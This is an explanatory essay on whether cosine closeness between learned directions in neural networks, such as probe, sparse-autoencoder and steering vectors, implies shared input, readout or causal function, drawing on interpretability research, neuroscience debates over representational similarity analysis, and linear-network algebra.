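# Does geometric closeness of learned directions imply shared function in a neural network?

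## Directions, angles and three meanings of shared function

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing long lists of numbers. In a language model, the input is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer has one such list for each token, called the token's activation vector. Interpretability researchers, who study what a trained network has learned and how it computes, describe much of what they find as directions in the space of these vectors. One direction might represent French text, another bugs in code, and another refusing a request. When the angle between two directions is small, researchers often infer that they have related functions. This is sometimes right, but "related functions" can be a claim about inputs, information or behaviour, and one of these claims can be true while another is false.

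Most language models today are transformers, in which the layers pass information through a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the vector that first encodes the token and the output of every layer so far. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds the result of its computation back in. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the design favours no particular set of axes and a single coordinate need not mean anything. Rotation preserves the angles between directions, which is one reason to use angles to compare them.

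The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a direction can represent a concept. Its best-known early evidence came from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as though a single direction represented gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. Some models arrange the days of the week around a circle, and some arrange numbers along a spiral when doing addition. The weak form survives, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular concept is a direction, so the survey recommends that researchers specify the model, layer, feature and data behind every claim. Networks may also hold more concepts than they have dimensions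 by using directions that are almost orthogonal (superposition).

### Finding directions and testing them

A probe is a linear classifier trained on activation vectors to predict a label. It computes a score w · x + b from the activation vector x, and the sign of the score determines the predicted label. The probe's direction is w scaled to length one. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. The activations did contain this information, but labeled by player instead of color, and probes trained to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99% at the fourth layer.

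A probe can find only what someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small two-layer network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. In their version the encoder first computes a strength for each dictionary feature i:

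fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the feature's encoder direction, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the feature stays off unless x reaches far enough along eᵢ. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from a constant vector b and the decoder directions dᵢ:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over many activation vectors:

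‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared term penalises bad reconstruction. The other term penalises feature activity with weight λ, which drives most features to zero on any given token. The largest Sonnet dictionary had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

Every dictionary feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. When researchers call two features close, they usually mean that their decoder directions are close, which leaves the encoder directions out of the comparison.

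Probes and SAEs propose directions, but a researcher has to intervene to learn what a direction does. In steering, the researcher adds a vector to the activations and observes how the model's behaviour changes. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, write this as h′ = h + αv, where h is the activation vector, v the direction and α the strength of the push. The linear representation hypothesis motivates this method. If a single direction encodes a feature, then adding or subtracting that direction gives a direct way to control the feature (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026). In a famous example, Templeton and colleagues took a Sonnet feature that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and held it at ten times its maximum natural strength, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

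Ablation instead removes a feature or direction to see what changes. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and switched off the active features one at a time. The five features with the largest effects on the answer "Sacramento" represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it is early evidence that how strongly a feature fires can be a poor guide to what it does.

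### Cosine similarity and what chance would give

The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for orthogonal directions and −1 for opposite ones. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, and a cosine of 0.3 to about 73 degrees. In thousands of dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are very unlikely to be even as close as 73 degrees.

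The cosine between two random unit vectors in d dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. If we rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. By symmetry, that coordinate has mean zero and its square averages 1/d, because the squares of all d coordinates sum to 1. For d = 4096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, notes that random vectors in high dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, proved the sharper result that the angles, suitably rescaled, approach a normal distribution around 90 degrees as the dimension grows.

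A search for a direction's nearest neighbour in a dictionary returns the largest of many cosines, so the result will be higher than a typical cosine even if the directions are random. Among 30,000 random vectors in 4096 dimensions, the nearest neighbour of a given vector has a cosine of about 0.065, roughly four standard deviations above zero. The closest of the roughly 450 million pairs has a cosine of about 0.09, according to a limit theorem of Cai and colleagues. A cosine of 0.3 is nineteen standard deviations from zero.

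The right cosine threshold depends on how many vectors are being searched. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compares the steering vectors for one concept in text and in images, and treats a cosine over 2/√d as above the baseline. That threshold is reasonable for a pair chosen in advance, but in a search through a dictionary of 30,000 vectors, nearly 700 would pass it by chance.

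A larger problem with this baseline is that activations do not spread evenly over the space. In UniAR, one of the models in the cross-modal study, random pairs of text activations from the middle layers had an average cosine of 0.75, and pairs of one text and one image activation averaged 0.65. Unrelated activation vectors share a large common component, so researchers often subtract the average activation before comparing them.

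Decoder directions raise a similar difficulty. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), a study of attempts to suppress personal data in a model's output, notes that decoder directions lie by construction in the region where activations lie, whereas a random vector is almost surely nearly orthogonal to that region. It therefore compares each chosen feature with 20 others from the same dictionary. The controls in *SteerCheck* (2026) include random directions confined to the eight dimensions along which activations vary most. Both papers built these controls for steering experiments, but such a restriction also affects angles. By the formula above, the standard deviation of a random cosine within eight dimensions is 1/√8, about 0.35, so a cosine of 0.3 is unremarkable there. Real dictionaries fall somewhere between this case and the whole space. Although a cosine of 0.3 rules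 out two independent draws from the whole space, the two directions could still be unrelated and merely share the few dimensions where most of the activity takes place.

### What two directions can share

Two directions that are closer than any reasonable baseline predicts may share a function in three senses. They have input similarity if they are active on the same inputs, readout similarity if they separate the same cases when used as classifiers, and causal similarity if adding or removing either one changes the network's later states or outputs in the same way.

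For dictionary features, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, give exact definitions of input and causal similarity. Their measure of input similarity between features j and k is

E[fⱼ fₖ] / √(E[fⱼ²] E[fₖ²])

where E stands for the average over inputs. It is 0 if the features never fire together and 1 if they always fire in proportion. For causal similarity, they remove feature j on every input and record how the output changes, do the same for feature k, and take the cosine between the two records. Readout similarity has a natural measure too, the correlation between the two classifiers' scores. This equals the ordinary cosine if the data vary equally in all directions; otherwise it equals a covariance-weighted cosine, which counts each dimension by how much the data vary along it.

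A construction from their appendix shows that these meanings can disagree. It starts with two orthogonal unit vectors u and v and forms the directions u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v, each rescaled to length one. Their cosine is 0.98, an angle of 11 degrees. If the data vary equally along u and v, the scores along the two directions also correlate at 0.98, and the directions are nearly interchangeable as classifiers. But if the later layers ignore u and respond only to v, adding one direction pushes the output exactly the opposite way from adding the other. Input similarity can also take any value, because it depends on the encoder. Suvorikova and colleagues build two features with the same decoder direction that never fire together, because one fires when the activation along that direction is at most 2 and the other when it is above 2.

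They also prove a formula that shows where the gap arises. If the later layers act linearly, causal similarity equals input similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two directions *after* those layers have transformed them. The angle before the transformation does not appear in the formula. Real networks are not linear, so for them the formula is only an approximation, which is good when the removed contributions are small. Still, it shows that a small angle can guarantee a shared effect only if the later layers roughly preserve angles, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

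In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave features of Google's Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. The input score is the share of a feature's top-activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens its decoder direction most promotes. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of those promoted tokens. One feature, which fires on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. When they amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and at a suitable strength it made the model write coherently about a girl's hair. Features rarely scored high on both. The fact that two features fire on the same words is therefore only weak evidence that they have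 the same effect on the output.

A feature can also match a target's direction closely but have no effect because the encoder never activates it for that target. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched features from two dictionaries, a good one and a deliberately degraded one, to 22 target features by cosine, and then ablated the matches. One match in the degraded dictionary had a cosine of 0.92, above the paper's 0.90 threshold for successful recovery, but ablating it changed nothing because it never fired for its target. Across all the matches, cosine correlated at 0.657 with the logarithm of how specifically ablation affected the target, though pooling a good dictionary with a bad one probably inflates the correlation.

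Researchers who compare whole networks make a similar distinction. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, survey measures of internal activations separately from measures of output, and note that similarity on one does not guarantee similarity on the other. For single concepts, Lee and colleagues distinguish showing that a probe can read a feature from showing that the model uses it.

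### Three inferences from angle to function

Researchers draw three inferences from the angles between directions, often without stating them: that close directions have the same function, that directions with the same function are close, and that orthogonal directions are independent. Each inference covers several different claims, because "function" may refer to inputs, readout or effects.

The argument that close directions share a function rests on simple arithmetic. As Khan and colleagues point out, if two directions have cosine c, pushing the activations a distance α along one also moves them αc along the other. At a cosine of 0.9, nine tenths of the push carries over. But the push also has a component perpendicular to the second direction, and later layers may respond to that component instead.

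The converse, that shared function implies closeness, can be false. If the later layers depend only on the sum of two orthogonal coordinates, increasing either one by the same amount has the same effect. Anyone who searches near a known feature, finds nothing, and concludes that nothing else has the same function is assuming this converse.

Much of the hope for precise steering rests on inferring independence from orthogonality. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) states the assumption that concepts that do not logically interfere correspond to orthogonal directions, so steering one should leave the others unchanged. This is a stronger claim than saying that orthogonal directions have different functions, because two directions can have different functions and still disturb each other. It also depends on a specially chosen inner product (a rule for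 measuring angles), which may not match the ordinary cosine. Observed orthogonality is also weak evidence of independence, because Lee and colleagues cite the finding that even random concepts are nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces, as the chance baseline predicts.

Of the three, researchers most want the inference from closeness to shared function to hold, because it would save computation. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* that anyone with the SAE's weights can compute cosines directly, without collecting activations or intervening on the model. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, one matrix multiplication yields all 134 million pairwise cosines. Interventions require far more computation. The ablations on Sonnet took a separate run of the model for each active feature at each token position.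 Khan and colleagues tested each feature at nine steering strengths on 100 prompts, which meant generating 900 texts per feature. Doing the same for all 16,384 features would take almost 15 million texts. They tested between 75 and 300 features in each setting.

Their results give some support to working from the weights. Features with close neighbours in the dictionary tended to need weaker steering to raise the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. The rank correlation between neighbour density and the required strength reached −0.546 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, but in Llama 3.1 8B the strongest correlation for any geometric measure was −0.266. The geometric measures could be used to rank features by how hard they were to steer, but not to predict the required strength. The experiment did not test whether steering a feature's neighbours instead would have produced the same behaviour.

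## The neuroscience dispute over reading function from geometry

Neuroscientists have long argued about a similar inference, though about whole systems rather than single directions. They record many neurons while a person or an animal looks at pictures, and treat the activity for each picture as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. They disagree about whether two brain regions, or a brain and an artificial network, work alike if they arrange these points alike. The points are activation vectors for particular stimuli, whereas the previous section compared learned directions. Experiments on both brains and networks have tested this inference from geometry to function.

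### Comparing two systems by their distances

*Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes the standard method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), in three steps. The researcher records two systems' responses to the same stimuli, computes the distance between every pair of responses within each system, and correlates the two sets of distances. The table of distances for one system is called its representational dissimilarity matrix.

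Suppose the stimuli are a cat, a dog and a car. Two neurons in a brain region respond to them with (2, 1), (7, 1) and (7, 13), and three units in a network layer respond with (1, 0, 2), (1, 3, 2) and (5, 3, 2). Nobody can subtract one system's responses from the other's, because the two spaces have different numbers of dimensions and no neuron corresponds to a particular unit. The distances within each system are comparable, however:

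| Pair | Brain region | Network layer |
|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 5 | 3 |
| dog and car | 12 | 4 |
| cat and car | 13 | 5 |

The two columns correlate at 0.92, and their rank correlation is 1 because both systems put the pairs in the same order. Three pairs are far too few for a real study, since two unrelated systems would agree on the order one time in six. A set of n stimuli forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a set of 92 images that researchers have used to compare humans with monkeys gives 4,186 distances, although these are not independent.

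The example uses straight-line distance, but correlation distance is more popular. It is 1 minus the correlation between two responses across neurons. That correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two responses after subtracting each response's average. Much of the RSA literature is therefore about angles.

### The case for geometry

Kriegeskorte and Kievit argue that the distances between a neural population's responses show which distinctions the population preserves and which it discards, and so what other brain regions could read from it. A classifier trained on the responses reveals less. It could separate animals from vehicles whether the responses to all the animals fall on a single point or form a loose cluster in which each animal has its own place. A later region could recover only the category in the first case, but could also tell individual animals apart in the second.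 Measuring the distances would distinguish the two cases.

The geometry also indicates how accessible the information is. The retina carries all the visual information that any later region has, because processing can lose information about the stimulus but cannot add any. Yet no simple weighted sum of retinal activity can identify an object's category. A weighted sum of activity is enough in inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual pathway important for recognising objects. Kriegeskorte and Kievit therefore describe the brain's computation as a series of changes in geometry.

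The argument can be exact for weighted sums. The distances among a set of points fix their arrangement except for shifts, rotations and reflections. If one system's responses are a rotated copy of another's, any weighted sum that extracts a category from the first will also work on the second once its weights are rotated the same way. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes a linear decoder as revealing one projection of the geometry, while the full distance matrix captures the information available in any linear projection. The distance matrix does this only if noise is equally strong in every direction, which researchers can achieve by rescaling the data.

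The argument concerns what a later region *could* extract with suitable weights. The distance matrix does not show which weights that region actually has or which stimulus properties produced the distances. Critics of RSA have raised both objections.

### Different features, same geometry

A system that responds only to how shiny an object is and one that responds only to its shape will both place glossy balloons near light bulbs and far from dogs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) would give the two systems a high similarity score even though they respond to different features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this a mimic effect and ran four studies to find out how easily it arises.

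The simplest study by Dujmović and colleagues uses 100 points in a plane, 50 in each of two clusters, and two systems defined by formulas. In one system, the similarity of two responses depends only on the straight-line distance between the inputs. In the other, it depends only on the angle between them, measured from the origin. When the clusters centre on (1, 8) and (8, 1), inputs from different clusters are far apart by either measure, and the two systems' similarity matrices correlate strongly. They then moved the centres to (1, 1) and (8, 8) and spread the clusters out more, without changing either system. The centres are still 9.9 apart, but the angle between them has fallen from 76 degrees to zero, and the correlation is low. Dujmović and colleagues call this dependence on the choice of stimuli a modulation effect.

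For a more realistic case, they used VGG-16, an image-recognition network, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories with 5,000 training images each. They trained one copy of the network on the ordinary photographs and others on photographs with a single pixel added at a position that depended on the category. In one condition, they searched for ten positions whose distances from one another correlated at over 0.90 with the distances between categories inside the ordinary network. Copies trained on these images classified new images perfectly when the pixel was present and performed near chance when it was missing, whereas the ordinary network ignored it. Yet on images with the pixel, the RSA score between one of these copies and the ordinary network was close to the score between two ordinary networks. When the distances between pixel positions were uncorrelated or negatively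 correlated with the ordinary network's distances, the copies scored much lower, though they relied on the pixel just as heavily.

The same method worked with recordings from the IT cortex of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images in eight categories. Dujmović and colleagues placed a white patch of five by five pixels on each image so that the distances between patches followed the distances between the monkeys' neural responses. Networks trained from scratch on these images relied entirely on the patch, yet the distances between their responses matched those in IT as well as those of a network trained on ordinary photographs, including the very large ImageNet collection.

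These two studies fitted the pixel positions to the geometry that the network was supposed to mimic, and natural images may not contain confounds that match it so closely. The last study did no such fitting, so it is harder to dismiss. It used 910 images in six categories, which form a hierarchy of animate and inanimate things, then humans and animals, then faces and bodies. The researchers placed the pixels by hand so that categories close together in the hierarchy had pixels close together in the image. Networks trained on five such arrangements correlated with human IT as strongly as networks trained on the unaltered images, while networks trained with randomly placed pixels correlated significantly less. Many visual features presumably follow the same hierarchy. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble ships in colour and texture as well as shape, so any of these features might produce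 the familiar match between networks and brains.

Dujmović and colleagues do not claim to have shown that confounds explain any published result, and their experiments do not refute the argument about readout. On images with the pixel, a later stage could sort a pixel network's responses into categories about as well as it could sort an ordinary network's. But the two networks differ in the inputs that drive them, so it would be a mistake to infer from their similar geometry that they respond to the same properties of the image. A low similarity score does not reliably indicate different functions either, because networks can compute the same function with differently arranged representations.

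### Does position fix content?

One could reply that the geometry *is* the representation, so the shape system and the shininess system do represent the same thing. Philosophers argued about a version of this view before RSA was named. In the 1980s, Paul Churchland proposed that a brain state gets its content from its position in a space of possible states. On this view, the experience of orange is what it is because it lies between red and yellow and far from blue.

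Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that two people can have a state at the same position only if they have the same space. No two brains have matching neurons, so the dimensions would have to correspond in some other way, presumably by standing for the same properties of the world. But then the theory needs an account of what the dimensions stand for, and content is what it was meant to explain. Fodor and Lepore also objected to holism, the view that the content of each state depends on its relations to all the others. If it does, any difference between two minds could change every concept they have, and it is unclear how two people could share one.

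Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered the objection about dimensions in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000), using essentially the method of RSA. They trained small networks with different input formats and numbers of internal units to classify colours. They measured the distances between each network's internal responses to different colours, then correlated these distances across networks. The correlations were high, so two networks could have similar arrangements of colours even though no unit in one corresponded to a unit in the other. This also makes holism less of a problem, because arrangements can be similar without being identical.

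Their answer shows that one can compare positions without matching the dimensions, but not that equal positions imply equal content. The mimic effect is a direct counterexample to that implication for anyone who thinks that content depends on what a state responds to in the world. A holist can accept that the shape system and the shininess system have the same content, but Dujmović and colleagues point out that the modulation effect is still a problem. Adding a matte balloon to the stimuli makes the two geometries differ, so the holist must also say which stimuli the comparison should include.

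### Activity that cancels before it reaches the muscles

Information can also be plainly visible in a region's geometry without affecting what the region sends out. Suppose that two neurons drive a muscle and that

force = n₁ + n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are changes in firing from the resting rate. The activity (1, 1) produces a force of 2, while (1, −1) produces none, because the two contributions cancel. Now suppose that (1, −1) occurs when an animal plans to reach to the left and (−1, 1) when it plans to reach to the right. These points are 2.8 apart, and the difference n₁ − n₂ identifies the plan perfectly. Yet the muscle does nothing in either case. The point (0.5, 0.5), by contrast, is only 0.7 from rest and produces a force of 1.

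Activity in the direction (1, −1) is called output-null, and activity in the direction (1, 1), which the weights pass on, is called output-potent. Any pattern of activity is the sum of an output-null part and an output-potent part, and only the output-potent part has an immediate effect. The pattern (1, −0.8) is only 6 degrees from (1, −1), but it produces a force of 0.2.

Kaufman, Mark Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, proposed that monkeys use such cancellation to prepare a movement without starting it. Their monkeys saw a target, waited for a signal and then reached for it. Neurons in the motor and premotor cortex were active throughout the wait, but the arm muscles hardly responded. The researchers fitted weights that predicted muscle activity from cortical activity during the movement, then applied those weights to the waiting period. The predicted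 output was very small, and most of the waiting-period activity was in the output-null dimensions. They found evidence of the same mechanism between the premotor cortex and the primary motor cortex, which it helps to drive.

The finding is disputed. Lebedev (2017), in a commentary also titled *Cortical activity in the null space*, cites earlier experiments in which Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues also computed a weighted sum of neural activity. While the monkey was still waiting, that sum pointed in the direction of the coming movement. It should have been near zero if all the preparation were output-null. Only Kaufman's monkeys had to keep their eyes on a central point during the wait, so eye position or attention may have affected either result.

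Lebedev also doubts that the fitted weights correspond to real connections. A regression can predict muscle activity from neurons that have no direct influence on the muscles, for example because the neurons and muscles share an input. Weights fitted during one activity also often fail during another, as decoders trained on forward walking typically do on backward walking. The small output in the waiting period might therefore mean only that the weights did not apply then. Anyone who infers a network's readout by regression has the same problem, but in an artificial network the actual weights are available.

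Preparation may also work differently for other movements. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied the part of the monkey's frontal cortex that helps the eyes follow a moving target. Preparatory changes in firing there predicted the later eye movement, which they take as evidence against the null-space account. They suggest that the region controls the gain, or how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion. If so, the activity has no effect while nothing is moving and a large effect once something moves, so whether a direction matters depends on the rest of the input.

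The dispute is about how much real brains rely on cancellation, and the arithmetic of the two-neuron example holds either way. *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space*, a 2024 review, describes output-null factors as essential to the overall computation, although they do not drive movement directly. For instance, preparatory activity may set up the movement that follows. An experimenter who removed it and checked only the immediate output would miss this effect.

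### Four tests for a representation

In *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) identify four tests that neuroscientists already use, usually without spelling them out, to judge whether a neural response represents a feature. The response should be sensitive to the feature, specific to it, invariant to other features, and functional, meaning that later processes use it.

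They define the first three with information theory. The entropy H of a variable measures how uncertain its value is, in bits. The mutual information I between two variables is the reduction in uncertainty about one from learning the other. For a feature s, a neural response r and some other feature n,

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

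where the bar means "given that s is known". Each runs from 0 to 1.

Pohl and colleagues use the example of a response to the ripeness of apples. Suppose that half the apples are ripe, and that half of each group are red and the rest green. The response has four levels, one for each combination of ripeness and colour. A decoder would read ripeness from it without error, so its sensitivity is 1. But the response represents colour just as well. It has an entropy of 2 bits, only one of which concerns ripeness, so its specificity is 0.5. Once ripeness is known, colour accounts for all the remaining variation, so the response's invariance to colour is 0.

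Testing function requires a causal test. If the response represents ripeness for the animal, changing the response should change whether the animal eats the apple. Pohl and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Salzman, Britten and Newsome, who electrically stimulated neurons tuned to a particular direction of motion and found that the animals' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they steer a model. Where stimulation is impossible, researchers can check whether the response predicts the animal's mistakes. Such a prediction is suggestive, but the response might still result from the decision instead of causing it.

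Distances help with some of these tests much more than with others:

| Test | What a distance matrix can contribute |
|---|---|
| Sensitive | Large distances between categories are good evidence |
| Specific | Little, because researchers usually average repeated responses first, which removes variation unrelated to the stimulus |
| Invariant | Small distances within a category are evidence, but only for features that vary among the stimuli |
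| Functional | Indirect evidence at best, if the distances match those in behaviour, such as judgements of similarity |

Even the evidence for sensitivity and invariance depends on the stimuli. Pohl and colleagues note that studies often use few stimuli that differ in many ways, so nobody can tell which difference the response follows. The pixel networks are an extreme case because the pixel's position determines the category in their training images, so no analysis of responses to those images could separate the two. Dujmović and colleagues separated them by changing the stimuli, removing the pixel, rather than by using a better measure of distance.

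### Better measures of distance

Supporters of RSA have nevertheless improved the measures, and some of the improvements answer real objections. One concerns noise. Two responses may be far apart only along a dimension that fluctuates wildly from trial to trial, where the difference is of little use to a later region. If δ is the difference between the average responses to two stimuli and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, a whitened measure replaces the squared distance with

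δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

When the noise is independent across dimensions, whitening divides each difference by the standard deviation of the noise before squaring. A difference of 3 where the noise has a standard deviation of 3 counts as 1, and a difference of 1 where the standard deviation is 0.5 counts as 2. Whitened distances better reflect what a linear reader could extract. Comparisons of probes use a related correction. But in the two-neuron example, whitening would leave the plans for left and right just as easy to tell apart, and the muscle would still not respond to either.

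Another worry is that measured distances may not be the true ones. Brain scanners record voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many thousands of neurons, and a voxel's signal is roughly a weighted sum of their activity. *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?* works out the resulting distortion for voxels with random, independent weights w. If two activity patterns differ by δⱼ in neuron j, the expected squared difference in one voxel is

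Var(w) Σⱼ δⱼ² + E(w)² (Σⱼ δⱼ)²

The first term is proportional to the true squared distance. The second depends only on the change in total activity and is zero when the weights average zero. Voxel weights cannot be negative, so their average is positive, which stretches the measured geometry along the dimension of overall activity. If the weights were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the measured squared distance from rest would be seven times as large for the pattern (1, 1) as for (1, −1), though both are equally far from rest.

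Subtracting each measured pattern's own average across voxels removes the unwanted term, because it makes each neuron's weights average zero across voxels. This helps to explain why the correlation distance, which includes this subtraction, has worked well in practice. The paper's reviewers at *eLife* doubted that voxel weights are independent, since neighbouring voxels pick up overlapping signals. One also warned that a stimulus might really raise activity everywhere, for example by arousing the animal, and that the subtraction would erase this effect. Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network, which avoids the sampling problem, but they still have to decide whether a shared component is a nuisance or part of the computation.

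Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, question whether all distances deserve equal weight. Very small distances are mostly noise. Very large ones may matter little, because once a reader can tell two stimuli apart perfectly, moving them further apart gains nothing. Their topological RSA chooses a lower limit l and an upper limit u and replaces each distance d with

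- 0 if d ≤ l
- (d − l) / (u − l) if l < d < u
- 1 if d ≥ u

Lin and Kriegeskorte tested a version of representational similarity analysis (RSA) that sets small distances between responses to stimuli to 0 and large ones to 1, which retains mainly the information about which stimuli are neighbours. They used brain scans of 24 people who had viewed 62 images, and tried to identify each of eight visual regions in one person by comparing its distance matrix with those of the other 23 people. The best setting set the smallest 40% of distances to 0 and the largest 35% to 1, but it did not significantly outperform ordinary RSA. Versions that emphasised neighbourhoods did about as well as those that emphasised exact distances (p = 0.43), and versions that considered only the very closest neighbours did worse. In a similar test on ten copies of an image-recognition network, trained from different random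 starting points, neighbourhoods and exact distances again did equally well at low noise, but exact distances did better at high noise.

So most of the distances can lose their exact values without making a region harder to recognise, but recognising a region is easier than explaining what it does. Topological RSA also starts from the same distance matrix as ordinary RSA. If two systems have identical matrices, the transformed matrices will also be identical, even if one system responds to shape and the other to shininess. To tell such systems apart, a researcher needs stimuli whose shape and shininess don't vary together. Finding out whether either feature affects behaviour requires an intervention.

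## Networks that compute the same function with different angles

Dujmović and colleagues showed that two systems can have the same geometry even though they respond to different features. Conversely, two networks can give the same output for every input even though the angles inside them differ. A few lines of algebra prove this for linear networks.

### Changing the angles but not the output

A two-layer linear network computes

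y = W₂ W₁ x

where x is the input, W₁x is the hidden vector (the activation vector of the middle layer) and y is the output. Take any invertible matrix A, replace W₁ with AW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂A⁻¹. The new network computes

(W₂ A⁻¹)(A W₁) x = W₂ W₁ x

so every output stays the same, but each hidden vector h has become Ah.

Suppose that two inputs produce the orthogonal hidden vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that W₂ is the identity matrix, so the output copies the hidden vector. Let A have the rows (1, 0.9) and (0, 0.436). It leaves (1, 0) unchanged and moves (0, 1) to (0.9, 0.436), which also has length one. The cosine between the two hidden vectors rises from 0 to 0.9. The new second layer has the rows (1, −2.064) and (0, 2.294). Applied to (0.9, 0.436), the first row gives 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 and the second gives 1, so the output is still (0, 1).

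Each row of the second layer is also a direction, since it reads off one output as a probe would. These rows were originally orthogonal too, but their cosine is now −0.9. The same two features therefore look almost identical when we compare the vectors that represent them, but almost opposite when we compare the weights that read them. Other choices of A can give any angle except 0 or 180 degrees, since an invertible matrix cannot make two independent vectors parallel.

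Adding (0.9, 0.436) to a hidden vector in the new network changes the output exactly as adding (0, 1) did in the old one. The correlation between two probes' scores also stays the same, provided the probes change along with the data.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured the effect of such changes in trained networks. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Cain multiplied the hidden vectors by an invertible matrix and adjusted the classifier's weights to compensate. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two images' hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average, and an image kept only about eight of its ten nearest neighbours. In a network for photographs, a matrix that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, compared with only 4.4 times for the matrix A above, changed the nearest neighbour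 of 37% of the images.

### Which solutions fix the angles

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every way a two-layer linear network with a wide enough hidden layer can fit a training set as well as possible. They divide these solutions into four classes. In the table, the size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries.

| Class of solution | What it minimises besides the error | Angles between hidden vectors |
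|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | The size of the product W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | The size of the hidden vectors plus the size of W₂ | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | The size of W₁ plus the size of W₂ | Fixed by the training data |

In one example, the network had to place items in a hierarchy. Braun and colleagues found a general solution that minimized the error even though the items' hidden vectors formed the shape of an elephant. They call such representations task-agnostic. In each of the two minimum-norm classes, the representations are task-specific. The hidden vectors can differ from one solution to another only by a rotation or reflection, so the angles between them are always the same.

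In minimum representation-norm solutions, the angles between hidden vectors carry information about function. The formula for these solutions implies that squaring the matrix of dot products between hidden vectors gives the matrix of dot products between outputs, so the hidden geometry alone determines how similar the outputs are. In minimum weight-norm solutions, the hidden geometry also depends on how similar the inputs are.

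A network's function can also change while its representation stays the same, because changing W₂ changes the output but not the hidden vectors. Braun and colleagues let networks drift at random among equally good solutions and compared them using RSA. The scores fluctuated unpredictably whenever a comparison included a task-agnostic network, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Scores between task-specific networks stayed constant, but a minimum representation-norm network and a minimum weight-norm network did not match perfectly even when they computed the same function.

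Why would a network have a task-specific representation at all? Braun and colleagues' answer is noise in the weights. An error in W₂ multiplies the hidden vector, so it does more damage when the hidden vectors are long. An error in W₁ reaches the output through W₂, so it does more damage when W₂ is large. With suitably scaled noise in the two layers, the expected extra loss is proportional to

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

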